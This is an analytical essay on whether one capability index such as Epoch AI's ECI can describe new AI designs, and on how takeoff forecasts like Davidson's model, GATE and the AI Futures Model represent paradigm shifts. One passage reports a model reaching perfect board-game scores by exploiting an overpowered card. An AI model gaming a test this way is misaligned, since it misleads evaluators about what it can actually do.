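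The ADeLe Team, which developed an alternative to factor analysis, attributes most of the disagreement to the choice of models and tests. Factor analysis works for people because the structure of human abilities is stable and psychologists spent decades building varied tests. Neither condition holds for AI, because developers replace the models every few months and the benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks, with a lot of maths and reasoning.

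Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracked how much of the variation among models on four benchmarks the first component accounted for over time. Its share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for those from the following months, and 64% for those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. We would expect this decline if the new training method had improved some abilities much more than others.

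But the last group contained only four models, which allows at most three components, so the largest must account for at least a third of the variation even in random data. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. The fall to 64% is therefore a reason to repeat the analysis with more models, but only weak evidence that general ability has begun to split into separate factors.

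### A shared ability, or many improved together?

A strong first component doesn't prove that a single ability causes the scores. Krakauer makes this point about human intelligence, where psychologists agree that scores on different tests rise together but still argue about why. Epoch AI offers two explanations for why language models' scores rise together.

On the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. On the "contingent" explanation, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers improve all these abilities at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation.

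If the deep explanation is right and also applies to the new design, improving the shared ability would help everywhere, much like a uniform compute multiplier. If the contingent explanation is right, the gain in each ability would depend on how much developers invested in that ability.

Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if improving one capability always improved the others. But specialised training might also improve many capabilities, in which case the spending would fit the deep explanation too.

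Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general ECI scores, a smaller gap than for earlier Claude models. Either Anthropic worked on maths or progress in other areas carried over, and we can't tell which from the scores.

Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual that developers have not trained them for. If scores rise with general capability, that supports the deep explanation, and if not, the contingent one. This is hard to do because outsiders don't know what the training data contain. Benchmarks also get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which could make models look less general than they are.

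Results on Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game, show how hard such a test is to interpret. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found that the best models in July scored far below an expert and did not improve over repeated games, although they did somewhat better than models from a year earlier. In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored perfectly on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the test now bans.

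A controlled experiment would show whether skills improve together because they rely on a shared ability or because developers invest in them at the same time. Comparing the scores of finished models can't separate these explanations. A developer could take copies of one model, train each on a different skill, and measure how much the other skills improved.

### What happens when a different design arrives

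Even the deep explanation would apply only to the kind of system researchers have tested. An invented example shows why. It has four systems, each with a score for language and a score for control.

| System | Language | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 10 |
| Model B | 40 | 12 |
| Model C | 60 | 14 |
| New design | 30 | 70 |

For the first three systems, the control score is exactly 8 plus a tenth of the language score. The correlation between the two scores is 1, so a single number describes each system perfectly. At a language score of 30, this formula predicts a control score of 11, but the new design scores 70. Including it lowers the correlation to about −0.24.

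The first principal component changes as well. For two scores put on the same scale, it accounts for (1 + |r|)/2 of the variation, where r is their correlation. That share falls from 100% to about 62%. Because r is now negative, the component gives the two scores opposite signs, so it now measures how far a system favours one ability over the other, not its general capability.

A large dataset could conceal the problem. Suppose it had 100 models at each of the first three points and only one model with the new design. The rank correlation would still be 0.99, but the prediction for the new design would be just as wrong. A score can therefore fit well on average and still fail completely on the one system a forecaster cares about.

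We can also learn very little about control from the original three models, because their scores range only from 10 to 14. More generally, the ADeLe Team point out that if nearly every model has an ability, or nearly every model lacks it, that ability can't explain differences between them, and factor analysis won't find it. This was true of the skills that ARC-AGI-3 tests when it launched.

Some new designs might not appear on the index. The ECI requires at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, and a program such as AlphaZero can't answer chemistry questions. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A low or missing score for a new kind of system may therefore reflect the choice of tests more than the system's potential.

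### People as a different kind of test-taker

People are a real example of a very different system. Most people can solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI, but they do little better than guessing on the science questions in GPQA. Many language models show the opposite pattern.

No single index can describe both people and AI models if people are better at puzzles and models are better at science. Every slope in the ECI formula is positive, so a test-taker with a higher capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark. When a person and a model have different indices, the formula therefore predicts that the one with the higher index does better at both puzzles and science. Epoch AI's difficulty scores reflect how hard tasks are for AI models, so a benchmark with a high difficulty score may be easy for most people.

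In late summer 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI extended the index to four abilities and included people as test-takers. They used nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. Each benchmark has four weights, which set how much it depends on each ability, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks most closely associated with them:

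| Axis | Typical tests | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and visual physics puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA and FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and office tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly solved tests | Unclear, because nobody ran these tests on recent models |

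The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than the single index did, which is good evidence that one dimension is too few once people are included. The scientific result needs careful interpretation, because tests such as GPQA reward broad recall, and doing well on them is different from doing research.

It is clearer that more than one axis is needed than which axes are right. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes until the researchers added two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new models usually improve on earlier ones from the same family. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those four the best models scored below the average person on fluid intelligence.

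### Deciding on the abilities in advance

The ADeLe Team avoids this problem by choosing the abilities before looking at the scores. The first version of ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) defines 18 abilities, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of different sciences, each with a scale for how much of it a task requires. For example, a difficult history question might require a lot of knowledge but little reasoning.

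The team rate every question on all 18 scales and use a model's results to build its capability profile. They can then predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly. They scored these predictions by how often the method gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 50%. On types of task the method had not seen, it scored between 73% and 85% for 15 models.

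The scales are useful for studying new designs because they describe the tasks and don't depend on which models have taken them. Adding an unusual system would shift the ECI's estimates of difficulty but wouldn't change the scales. Someone still has to identify the right abilities to measure, though. The first version was for language models, and a robot would need additional scales. The 15 models it covered are also old, with OpenAI's o1 among the most recent.

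Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. The team says these two claims are inconsistent, which is a weaker argument against the single index than their others. If every model is good at chemistry and bad at visual puzzles, each one is jagged, but a single number may still explain the differences between them, even though it hides the strengths and weaknesses they share.

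### Which tests go into the score

The ECI also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates each model's capability using only tests from one field. If a model has a maths ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155, it does as well on maths as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Claude models have usually had a higher software ECI than general ECI.

The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to produce a version for that field. A new design that made models far better at hacking but at nothing else would barely raise their scores on the general index.

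Epoch AI warns against using the separate indices to find out whether some abilities improve faster than others, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The indices can show that one company's models are unusually good at maths, or that one release made a sudden jump, but not that maths has improved faster than coding over several years.

The score also depends on how designers divide up tests. If they split one benchmark into two similar halves, the method counts it almost twice. Results are also missing for most combinations of model and test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had 1,324 of 6,802 possible scores, or about a fifth. Few models had done well on the newest and hardest tests, so the fit probably made those tests look harder than they are.

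Benchmark designers also respond to the models by writing tests that separate the best current systems, which often means testing whatever those systems have recently become good at. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay published on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to rotating the axis. If many new tests involve coding, a model especially good at coding will seem like a large advance in general capability.

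According to the essay, this could explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024, when reasoning models and many new reasoning tests appeared at about the same time. In its analysis, the newer benchmarks separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. The essay notes that this fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because the newer tests might just measure the same ability better.

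### How far apart are the points on the scale?

Comparing the size of two improvements requires a scale with equal steps. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. The essay on the y-axis argues that benchmark results can't establish that the steps are equal. The results can show that one model is better than another, but the distance between the two models comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

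On the logistic curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a typical benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. A different curve would give different distances. We could replace every capability C with g(C), where g is any function that keeps the models in the same order. If we also changed the shape of the benchmark curves to match, every predicted score would stay the same. Only the decision to use a logistic curve for every benchmark rules out such a replacement.

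In practice, reasonable changes to the curve have little effect on the overall results. The essay cites a comparison in which the logistic curve and a straight line with limits at 0% and 100% fitted the data about equally well. It also finds that the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, and concludes that the choice of curve matters mainly for small differences.

Equal steps in benchmark performance may not be equal steps in anything people care about. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Steady progress on the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, and we can't tell from the data alone which measure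 better represents capability.

Treating the time horizon as a direct measure of capability leads to odd conclusions. The essay puts it at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that one update added more than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, but on a logarithmic scale it was about 1.3 doublings. The essay describes economic measures as the least bad alternative, because a dollar of revenue or a lost job matters in its own right. But these measures depend on prices, products and habits as well as on what a model can do.

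### From a capability score to a compute multiplier

Compute multipliers partly avoid the problem of choosing a scale for the y-axis. Calculating one only requires comparing how much compute the old and new methods need to reach the same score, so stretching the scale doesn't change the answer. A new design could reach the same score with a tenth of the compute without being "ten times as capable", a phrase that may have no clear meaning.

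This protection disappears when the old method has never reached the new score and someone has to extrapolate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the capability gained for each unit of ln F, and b represents the algorithm's quality. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The paper's central values, on its original scale, are Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, which give a factor of about 6 a year.

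The answer is very sensitive to k, which the researchers estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models. The original Llama gives a factor of 5 a year, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 to 50.

The calculation also assumes that the multiplier is the same at every scale and on every benchmark. The gain doesn't change with scale because k is fixed. C alone determines a model's expected score on every benchmark, so an old model with enough compute to reach the new model's C would be expected to match it on all of them. A multiplier calculated from the ECI in this way therefore can't be evidence that a new design helps every ability equally. That evidence has to come from the gaps between the scores that C predicts and the scores the new design gets.

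### What the score can still predict

The best defence of a single capability score is that it predicts results that were not used to calculate it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared its scores with one such set of results, METR's time horizons. The researchers fitted a line using about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test was 62%.

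Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) ran a much larger test in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of the scores, and tried to predict those from the rest. Their method describes each model with two numbers, because two gave the most accurate predictions. Half of the predictions were within 4.6 percentage points of the real score.

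Scores from five benchmarks, covering science, general knowledge, coding and puzzles, were enough to get most of this accuracy. The median error on a model's other results was 3.93 points. The researchers also predicted results for 27 models using only data from before each model's release, plus five of its own scores, with a median error of 4.83 points.

This strongly supports using one or two numbers to describe current language models. An error of 5 points is small compared with the difference between a weak model and a strong one, and running every benchmark can cost thousands of dollars. These numbers are less useful for separating the leading models, which often differ by only a few points. A median also leaves out the worst cases, which a forecaster interested in a new design needs to know about.

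The 27 later models were all language models, and the method needed five scores from each before it could predict the rest. It can help describe an existing system, but it can't forecast the profile of a design that nobody has built. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's tool estimates the probability that each prediction is trustworthy. They found that predictions are less reliable when the data contain few similar models, and the first system of a new kind would have none.

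## How do forecasts of AI takeoff represent a new paradigm?

Forecasting models mostly represent a new paradigm as extra effective compute, if they represent it at all. They estimate the length of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating some cognitive work to automating all of it and beyond. The models work well for a design that makes every computation more productive. They work less well for a design that changes how fast capability grows with compute, and hardly any can represent one that changes which tasks AI learns first.

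### Level, slope and order

Most of these models share a simple rule. If A is the efficiency of the algorithms and C is training compute, each task i has a threshold θᵢ, and AI can do the task once

A × C ≥ θᵢ.

A new design could change this in three ways:

- **Level.** A rises by some factor m for every task, as with the uniform multiplier.
- **Slope.** Each further tenfold increase in compute takes AI past more thresholds than it used to.
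- **Order.** Some thresholds fall and others rise, so tasks arrive in a different sequence.

A single compute multiplier, m, can't describe a new design that changes the order in which capabilities are learned. Suppose the old design needs 10²⁸ FLOP to learn coding and 10³⁴ to learn robot control, while the new design needs 10³¹ for coding and 10²⁹ for control. A forecaster has to set m to 100,000 to get control right, but the model then predicts that the new design will learn coding with 10²³ FLOP, 100 million times less than it needs.

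A more flexible curve from effective compute to capability wouldn't fix this, because under any function of the product A × C, the new design is still equivalent to the old one with more compute.

### One list of tasks

In 2023, Tom Davidson, first author of the paper that defined the compute-equivalent gain, published a compute-centric model of takeoff with the funder Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

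Davidson's answer depends on the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute the second kind of AI needs. His best guess was four orders of magnitude (10,000 times), though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. In his central scenario, AI can perform 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP and all of them at 10³⁶, both measured with 2020 algorithms.

The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggested about two orders of magnitude, but he called the extrapolation heroic.

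The speed of crossing comes from another product:

effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

With human investment alone, Davidson expected this to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so four orders of magnitude would take eight years. Once he included AI's contributions to research and the economy, his central scenario took five years. The median across 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions was about three years.

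The framework treats a new design as a gain in software efficiency. A design ten times as efficient would cover one of the four orders of magnitude at once, saving about two years at the human-only pace. Davidson explicitly assumes that AI able to do all cognitive tasks will come from improving and scaling up "approaches within the current ML paradigm", and that some amount of compute would have been enough to build it with the ideas of 2020. These assumptions rule out a design with no finite compute multiplier.

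He accounted for larger surprises outside the simulation. He gave about a 6% chance to a jump, somewhere around human-level ability, worth more than ten years of progress at earlier rates. Largely because of this, he put about 10% more probability on a takeoff of under a year than his simulations produced.

*GATE* uses the same gap in a larger model of the economy. Between the level where automation starts to rise and the level where it is complete, the share of tasks that AI can automate is

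f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ E − log₁₀ T + Δ) / Δ.

Here E is effective training compute, adjusted upwards because a model can do harder tasks if it computes for longer at runtime. T is the amount needed to automate every task, Δ is the effective FLOP gap, and f₀ is the share of tasks automated at the start. If f₀ is 10% and Δ is 4, every tenfold rise in E adds 22.5 percentage points to the share of tasks automated. This increase is the same whether the rise in E came from more chips or a new design, and regardless of what the new design is good at.

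GATE orders tasks from 0 (the simplest) to 1 (the most complex). When f is 0.4, AI can do every task up to 0.4 and none beyond it. According to a footnote, economic incentives can change when tasks are automated but not the order.

The limitations section of *GATE* explains that some improvements reduce the compute needed for tasks already in reach, while a new architecture might make new tasks possible but barely reduce the compute needed for the others. Counting both as effective compute could make the forecast too early or too late. *GATE* defends using effective compute as the unit because it is useful, because companies such as Anthropic use it in their own planning, and because nobody understands how the two kinds of improvement are related well enough to model them separately. The last point is a fair reason to leave the distinction out of the model, but it isn't evidence that the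 distinction is small.

GATE is more flexible about slope, since its equations would work with any curve relating compute to automation, including one that becomes steeper after 10³⁴ FLOP. An optional extension assigns probabilities to several curves and lets investors learn which one is right. But both features tie any change in slope to an amount of effective compute, so neither can represent a research team discovering, in a particular year, a design with a different curve.

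In GATE, better software makes all computing power count for more, including the chips that run finished models. GATE would therefore overestimate how many "digital workers" a design could supply if it needed less compute to train but no less to run.

### Separate curves for coding and research

The AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), concentrates on AI research. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. The model works in a loop:

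1. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency.
2. The share of coding tasks that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute.
3. AI's "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, also rises with the logarithm of effective compute.
4. Coding and taste speed up research, which raises software efficiency and takes the model back to step 1.

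This model comes closer to a capability profile than Davidson's model or GATE does, because coding and taste have separate curves. A forecaster who expects a future design to have unusually good judgement can give AI more taste at the moment it masters coding, which speeds up the next stage of takeoff. Davidson's model has a similar setting for how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy, and he ranked it among the seven that matter most for takeoff speed. In both models, the forecaster has to choose these settings before the simulation starts, so they describe one design throughout and can't represent a second design with different strengths arriving partway through.

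The AI Futures forecast is very sensitive to the slope of the time-horizon trend. The original version set the compute needed for an Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizon. With Kokotajlo's settings, the forecast date for that milestone was 2029 if each doubling of the time horizon came more easily than the last. With a steady exponential trend, the date was 2034, or 2030 if the horizon kept doubling about every four months, as it had recently.

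Kokotajlo wondered whether to model new paradigms as a yearly chance of "changing the slope", but the published forecast extrapolates a single curve. He thought the current paradigm might be limited in its ability to learn continually after training and to learn from small amounts of data. But he also thought that much larger versions of current systems might automate most AI research without overcoming either limitation, and that new paradigms would follow soon afterwards. On this view, a new paradigm is more likely to be a result of takeoff than a requirement for it.

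Later updates changed the evidence more than the structure. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. In the summer, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) added AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster programmers work with AI) as alternatives to the time horizon.

A simplified version of the uplift method uses only three numbers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the uplift at the Automated Coder milestone at 20, and estimated that the part above 1 doubles every five months. Growing that part from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The calculation doesn't include any algorithms, so it could represent a new paradigm only as a change in the doubling time or the target uplift.

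All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. Their agreement somewhat supports the forecast for current systems, but it is much weaker evidence about a different design, because all three methods extend trends from language models.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* converts effective compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index by assuming that each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points, which rules out a change of slope on that scale. Yet it calls the idea that training compute alone determines capability "increasingly fraught". It adds that effective compute can't be defined without some measure of capability, since "equally capable" would have no meaning.

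One change to the forecasting model does matter for new paradigms. It now simulates the training of the leading AI system, so a better algorithm helps only after a company has trained a system with it. This delay makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. A completely new design would presumably face at least as long a delay, because the company would have to train a system from scratch.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cuts the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to 8 but has the same problem. In most of its simulations, AI efficiency rises between 1,000-fold and 10 million-fold by 2035. For increases this large, the figure depends heavily on the reference algorithm, and it doesn't distinguish between achieving familiar abilities with less compute and gaining new ones.

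### When AI improves its own software

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve their own algorithms fast enough that progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's model of this process, by Davidson and Houlden, turns on how quickly research gets harder. The standard equation for this kind of model is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ.

R is research effort, λ accounts for the waste from adding more researchers at once, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms improve. If AI does all the research with a fixed supply of chips, better algorithms let more AI researchers run, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β).

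Progress accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Davidson's 2023 model used an r of about 1.25.

In this framework, a new design can raise A, or it can change r by making further research easier or harder. The framework has no sequence of tasks that a design could rearrange. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson and Houlden estimate r mainly from how quickly the compute needed for a given performance has fallen. They adjust the estimate upwards because better algorithms also make AI more capable at the same compute, and they convert everything into a number of parallel workers.

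That conversion is open to Tadepalli's objection that no number of first-year students adds up to one Alec Radford. AI Futures also considers parallel workers a less natural unit than research taste, and its model lets taste improve directly.

Using taste makes the effect of a steeper slope easy to see. With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, research taste alone could not sustain an explosion, because each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. If m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, the simplified equations give the ratio between one doubling time and the previous one as

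b = 2^(β/m − 1).

A ratio of 1.2 means β/m is about 1.26, so a new design that increased m by a little more than a quarter would bring b below 1, and each doubling would take less time than the last. The forecasters disagree by more than that about current systems. Lifland's setting for how quickly AI gains taste was 2.1, and Kokotajlo's was 3. A modest change in slope could turn a slowing takeoff into an accelerating one, which a modest jump in level wouldn't do.

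The table summarises what each model can represent.

| Model | Jump in level | Steeper return to compute | New order of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model | Yes, through software | By setting a smaller gap before the run | No, apart from a fixed difference between AI research and other work |
| GATE | Yes, through software | Yes, at a chosen level of effective compute | No |
| AI Futures Model | Yes, after training a new system | By choosing steeper curves before the run | Partly, between coding and taste, but not during the run |
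| Forethought's model | Yes, through software | Only indirectly, through r | No, it has no list of tasks |

Anyone can stop one of these simulations, change the settings and restart it. The result would then depend on the date and size of the shift they entered.

### If one doubling did the work of a thousandfold

An example from an online discussion of takeoff shows how large gains in a new paradigm can be when measured in the old unit. In this hypothetical paradigm, each doubling of compute improves capability as much as a 1,000-fold increase does today. Researchers then make the new paradigm's algorithms 100 times as efficient.

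1. A 100-fold gain is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 doublings.
2. Each doubling is worth a factor of 1,000, or three orders of magnitude, in the old paradigm.
3. The whole gain is therefore worth 6.6 × 3, or about 20 orders of magnitude, in the old unit.

Both figures are correct. The gain is 100-fold if the reference algorithm is an early version of the new design, and about 10²⁰-fold if it is today's algorithm. It would be wrong to say that capability had soared while effective compute hardly changed, unless effective compute is measured against the new design.

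A forecaster who confused the two units could make a very large error. In Davidson's central scenario, the gap from 20% to 100% of tasks is four orders of magnitude. A gain entered as 100-fold would cover half of that gap, while a gain entered as 20 orders of magnitude would cover it five times over. In the new paradigm, a system at the 20% mark could cross the gap with 2.5 times as much compute. If compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, that would take about ten months, compared with eight years in the old paradigm.

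A gain of twenty orders of magnitude conflicts with other parts of the model. If software doubles 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative research, a 100-fold gain takes 5.3 doublings of research, or about 40 times as much. Twenty orders of magnitude would take 53 doublings, or about 10¹⁶ times as much, which is more research than anyone could ever do. The estimate of returns to research comes from data on the old paradigm, so the forecaster would have to estimate them again for the new one, along with any ceiling on software efficiency, which GATE lets users set.

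The figure of 10²⁰ would also be impossible to check. To match a new-paradigm training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, an old-paradigm run would need 10⁴⁷ FLOP. *GATE* cites an estimate that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP. The multiplier is finite only because the example assumes that the old curve continues at the same slope for another 20 orders of magnitude. If the curve levelled off before then, no finite multiplier would exist.

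In the example, only the slope changes, so a model with an adjustable curve could represent it. The example doesn't show whether AI systems in the new paradigm would learn tasks in the same order.

### Counting in years of progress

Forecasters sometimes avoid these huge factors by measuring a gain in years of AI progress, or how long it would have taken at a recent pace. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, the gain in the example would equal 20 years of progress. Davidson similarly defined a large discontinuity as more than ten years of earlier progress.

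Years are easier to grasp than 20 orders of magnitude, and they also work well for small jumps. If a new model does in one month what the recent trend would have delivered in twelve, people can compare that jump with twelve months of progress they remember.

The number of years a jump represents depends on which period sets the pace, though. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, so a jump of two years at the later pace is a jump of nearly four at the earlier one. Compute, research staff and spending grew in both periods, so a "year" of progress includes the effect of a year's growth in those inputs. It would have been a smaller gain if they had stayed flat.

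Measuring a large jump in years of progress relies on the same extrapolation as before. Nobody has seen what 20 more years of the old paradigm would produce, and it might stop improving after five. Calling the gain 20 years hides this uncertainty by making the gain sound familiar.

Measuring progress in years doesn't solve the problem of order either. A new design could be ten years ahead of the trend at controlling robots and two years behind at writing software, and averaging those figures would hide what was new about it. A forecaster can do better by using a separate number of years for each ability, but the resulting capability profile wouldn't fit into a model that takes one number.

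### Are past shifts already in the trend?

The best argument for leaving paradigm shifts out of a forecasting model is that the historical data already include their effects. During the years those data cover, researchers replaced LSTMs with transformers, corrected the balance between model size and training data, and trained models to reason at length. A trend fitted to the data reflects those changes, so adding a separate term for similar future discoveries would count their effects twice.

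Compute-based forecasting has one striking success. According to *GATE*, Hans Moravec estimated in 1976 that computer vision had 1.6 million times less processing power than the human visual system. At the pace of Moore's law, closing that gap would take about 40 years, and by 2016 computers were very good at recognising images. The forecast held even though researchers had completely changed their methods in the meantime. But *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that Moravec also predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Given that record, one good forecast is weak support for the method.

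The argument would be strongest if progress came from many small, independent discoveries, because the variation among them would mostly average out. Language models don't fit that pattern well. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of their efficiency gain up to 2023 to a single change, the switch to the transformer.

That result also helps the defence, since the transformer's growing advantage made one invention look like years of steady improvement. A future paradigm might arrive just as smoothly, with an advantage that starts small and becomes large. It would still change the slope, and a forecast made before the invention would not have predicted that change from the size of the first gain.

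Reasoning models are a more recent problem for the defence, because the trend before 2024 didn't include their effect. In December 2025 Kokotajlo suspected that the faster pace since then was temporary, because companies had rapidly increased the compute they spent on reinforcement learning and couldn't keep doing so once it made up most of their training compute. The summer update still put the index's growth at 15 points a year, about the average since April 2024. That figure shows no sign of the slowdown he expected, although a short slowdown might not show up in it yet.

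The defence is weakest for rare shifts. If a shift much larger than any of these had a 3% chance of happening each year, there would be a 65% chance of seeing none in the 14 years from 2012 to 2026. Even if the yearly chance were 19%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. We can therefore learn little from a smooth record of this length about shifts that might happen once in a decade or two.

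The trend in average scores also doesn't show the order in which abilities improve. Past changes may have altered which abilities improved while the average kept rising at a steady rate. So the defence works best for changes of level that resemble past ones, and is much weaker against an unusually steep slope or a different sequence of tasks.

Kokotajlo's idea of a yearly chance would let a forecaster include larger shifts without guessing their date. For example, Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years to cross at his human-only pace. The results below add a 10% chance each year that someone discovers a design that permanently speeds up the crossing. They ignore the time needed to train the first system.

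| Yearly chance of discovery | Speed-up | Median time to cross | Chance of crossing within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8 years | 0% |
| 10% | 2 times | 7.3 years | 0% |
| 10% | 10 times | 6.7 years | 13% |
| 20% | 2 times | 5.6 years | 0% |
| 20% | 10 times | 3.6 years | 26% |

The tenfold case is close to the paradigm in which one doubling achieves what used to take a thousandfold increase. If the chance of discovering the new design is 10% a year, making the design five times more powerful shortens the median takeoff by only about seven months, because most of that time passes before anyone discovers it. The extra power has a larger effect on the chance of a very short takeoff, which a forecast that reported only the median would not show.

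## How much do uneven gains change a forecast of automated AI research?

Uneven gains can speed up AI research far less than their average suggests if research needs several kinds of work and one can't replace another. In a simple model with two kinds of work, one set of gains raises output 100-fold, while another with the same average raises it only twofold. Measurements from late 2026 show that AI does some research tasks much better than others. How easily one kind of research work can replace another is much less certain.

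### The same average, very different output

Suppose research output depends on two kinds of work, such as writing code and deciding which experiments to run. Economists often combine inputs like these with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (½ × x₁^ρ + ½ × x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each kind of work done and Y is research output, all relative to today, so each starts at 1. The two halves are weights that set how much each kind of work matters. The parameter ρ sets how well extra work of one kind makes up for a shortage of the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 0 when neither kind can replace the other at all and infinite when they are interchangeable.

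Now compare two sets of productivity gains. In the balanced case, both kinds of work become 100 times as productive. In the uneven case, one becomes 10,000 times as productive and the other doesn't change. The geometric mean is 100 in both cases. When ρ is −1, the uneven gain gives

Y = 1 / (½ × 1/10,000 + ½ × 1) ≈ 2.

| ρ | σ | Balanced gain | Uneven gain | Limit if the one gain were infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
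| −1 | 0.5 | 100 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.64 | 0.61 | 100 | 2.9 | 3 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 100 | 15 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | None |
| 1 | Infinite | 100 | 5,000 | None |

The average gain is enough for a forecast only at ρ = 0, because the formula then becomes the geometric mean. The second and third rows use values from Tadepalli, who gives 0.61 as his central estimate of σ and 0.83 as the top of his range.

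The first row describes a project with two consecutive steps that take equal time. If one step becomes 10,000 times faster, the project still takes just over half its original time, because the other step hasn't changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies the same arithmetic to an AI system in which two processes add up to the total compute required, and AI can help improve only one of them. Progress accelerates for a while, then stalls as the other process comes to account for most of the compute, a pattern the paper calls a "growth spurt".

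The gains of 100 and 10,000 in this example are productivity gains, which measure how much more work gets done with the same people and chips. They are not compute multipliers, because a compute multiplier does not determine how much more research the new design can do.

### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the coding agents used in the company's own research completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models for users.

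The second figure is a little surprising because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI should help most where results are easy to check, and gives inference efficiency as an example.

Suppose a project needs equal human time for monitoring and for inference code, and agents take over 79% of the monitoring and 25% of the inference work. If staff can switch between the two, the work left for them is the average of 21% and 75%, or 48%, and they finish about 2.1 times as fast. If each job needs its own specialists, the inference team still has 75% of its work to do, so the project finishes only about 1.3 times as fast.

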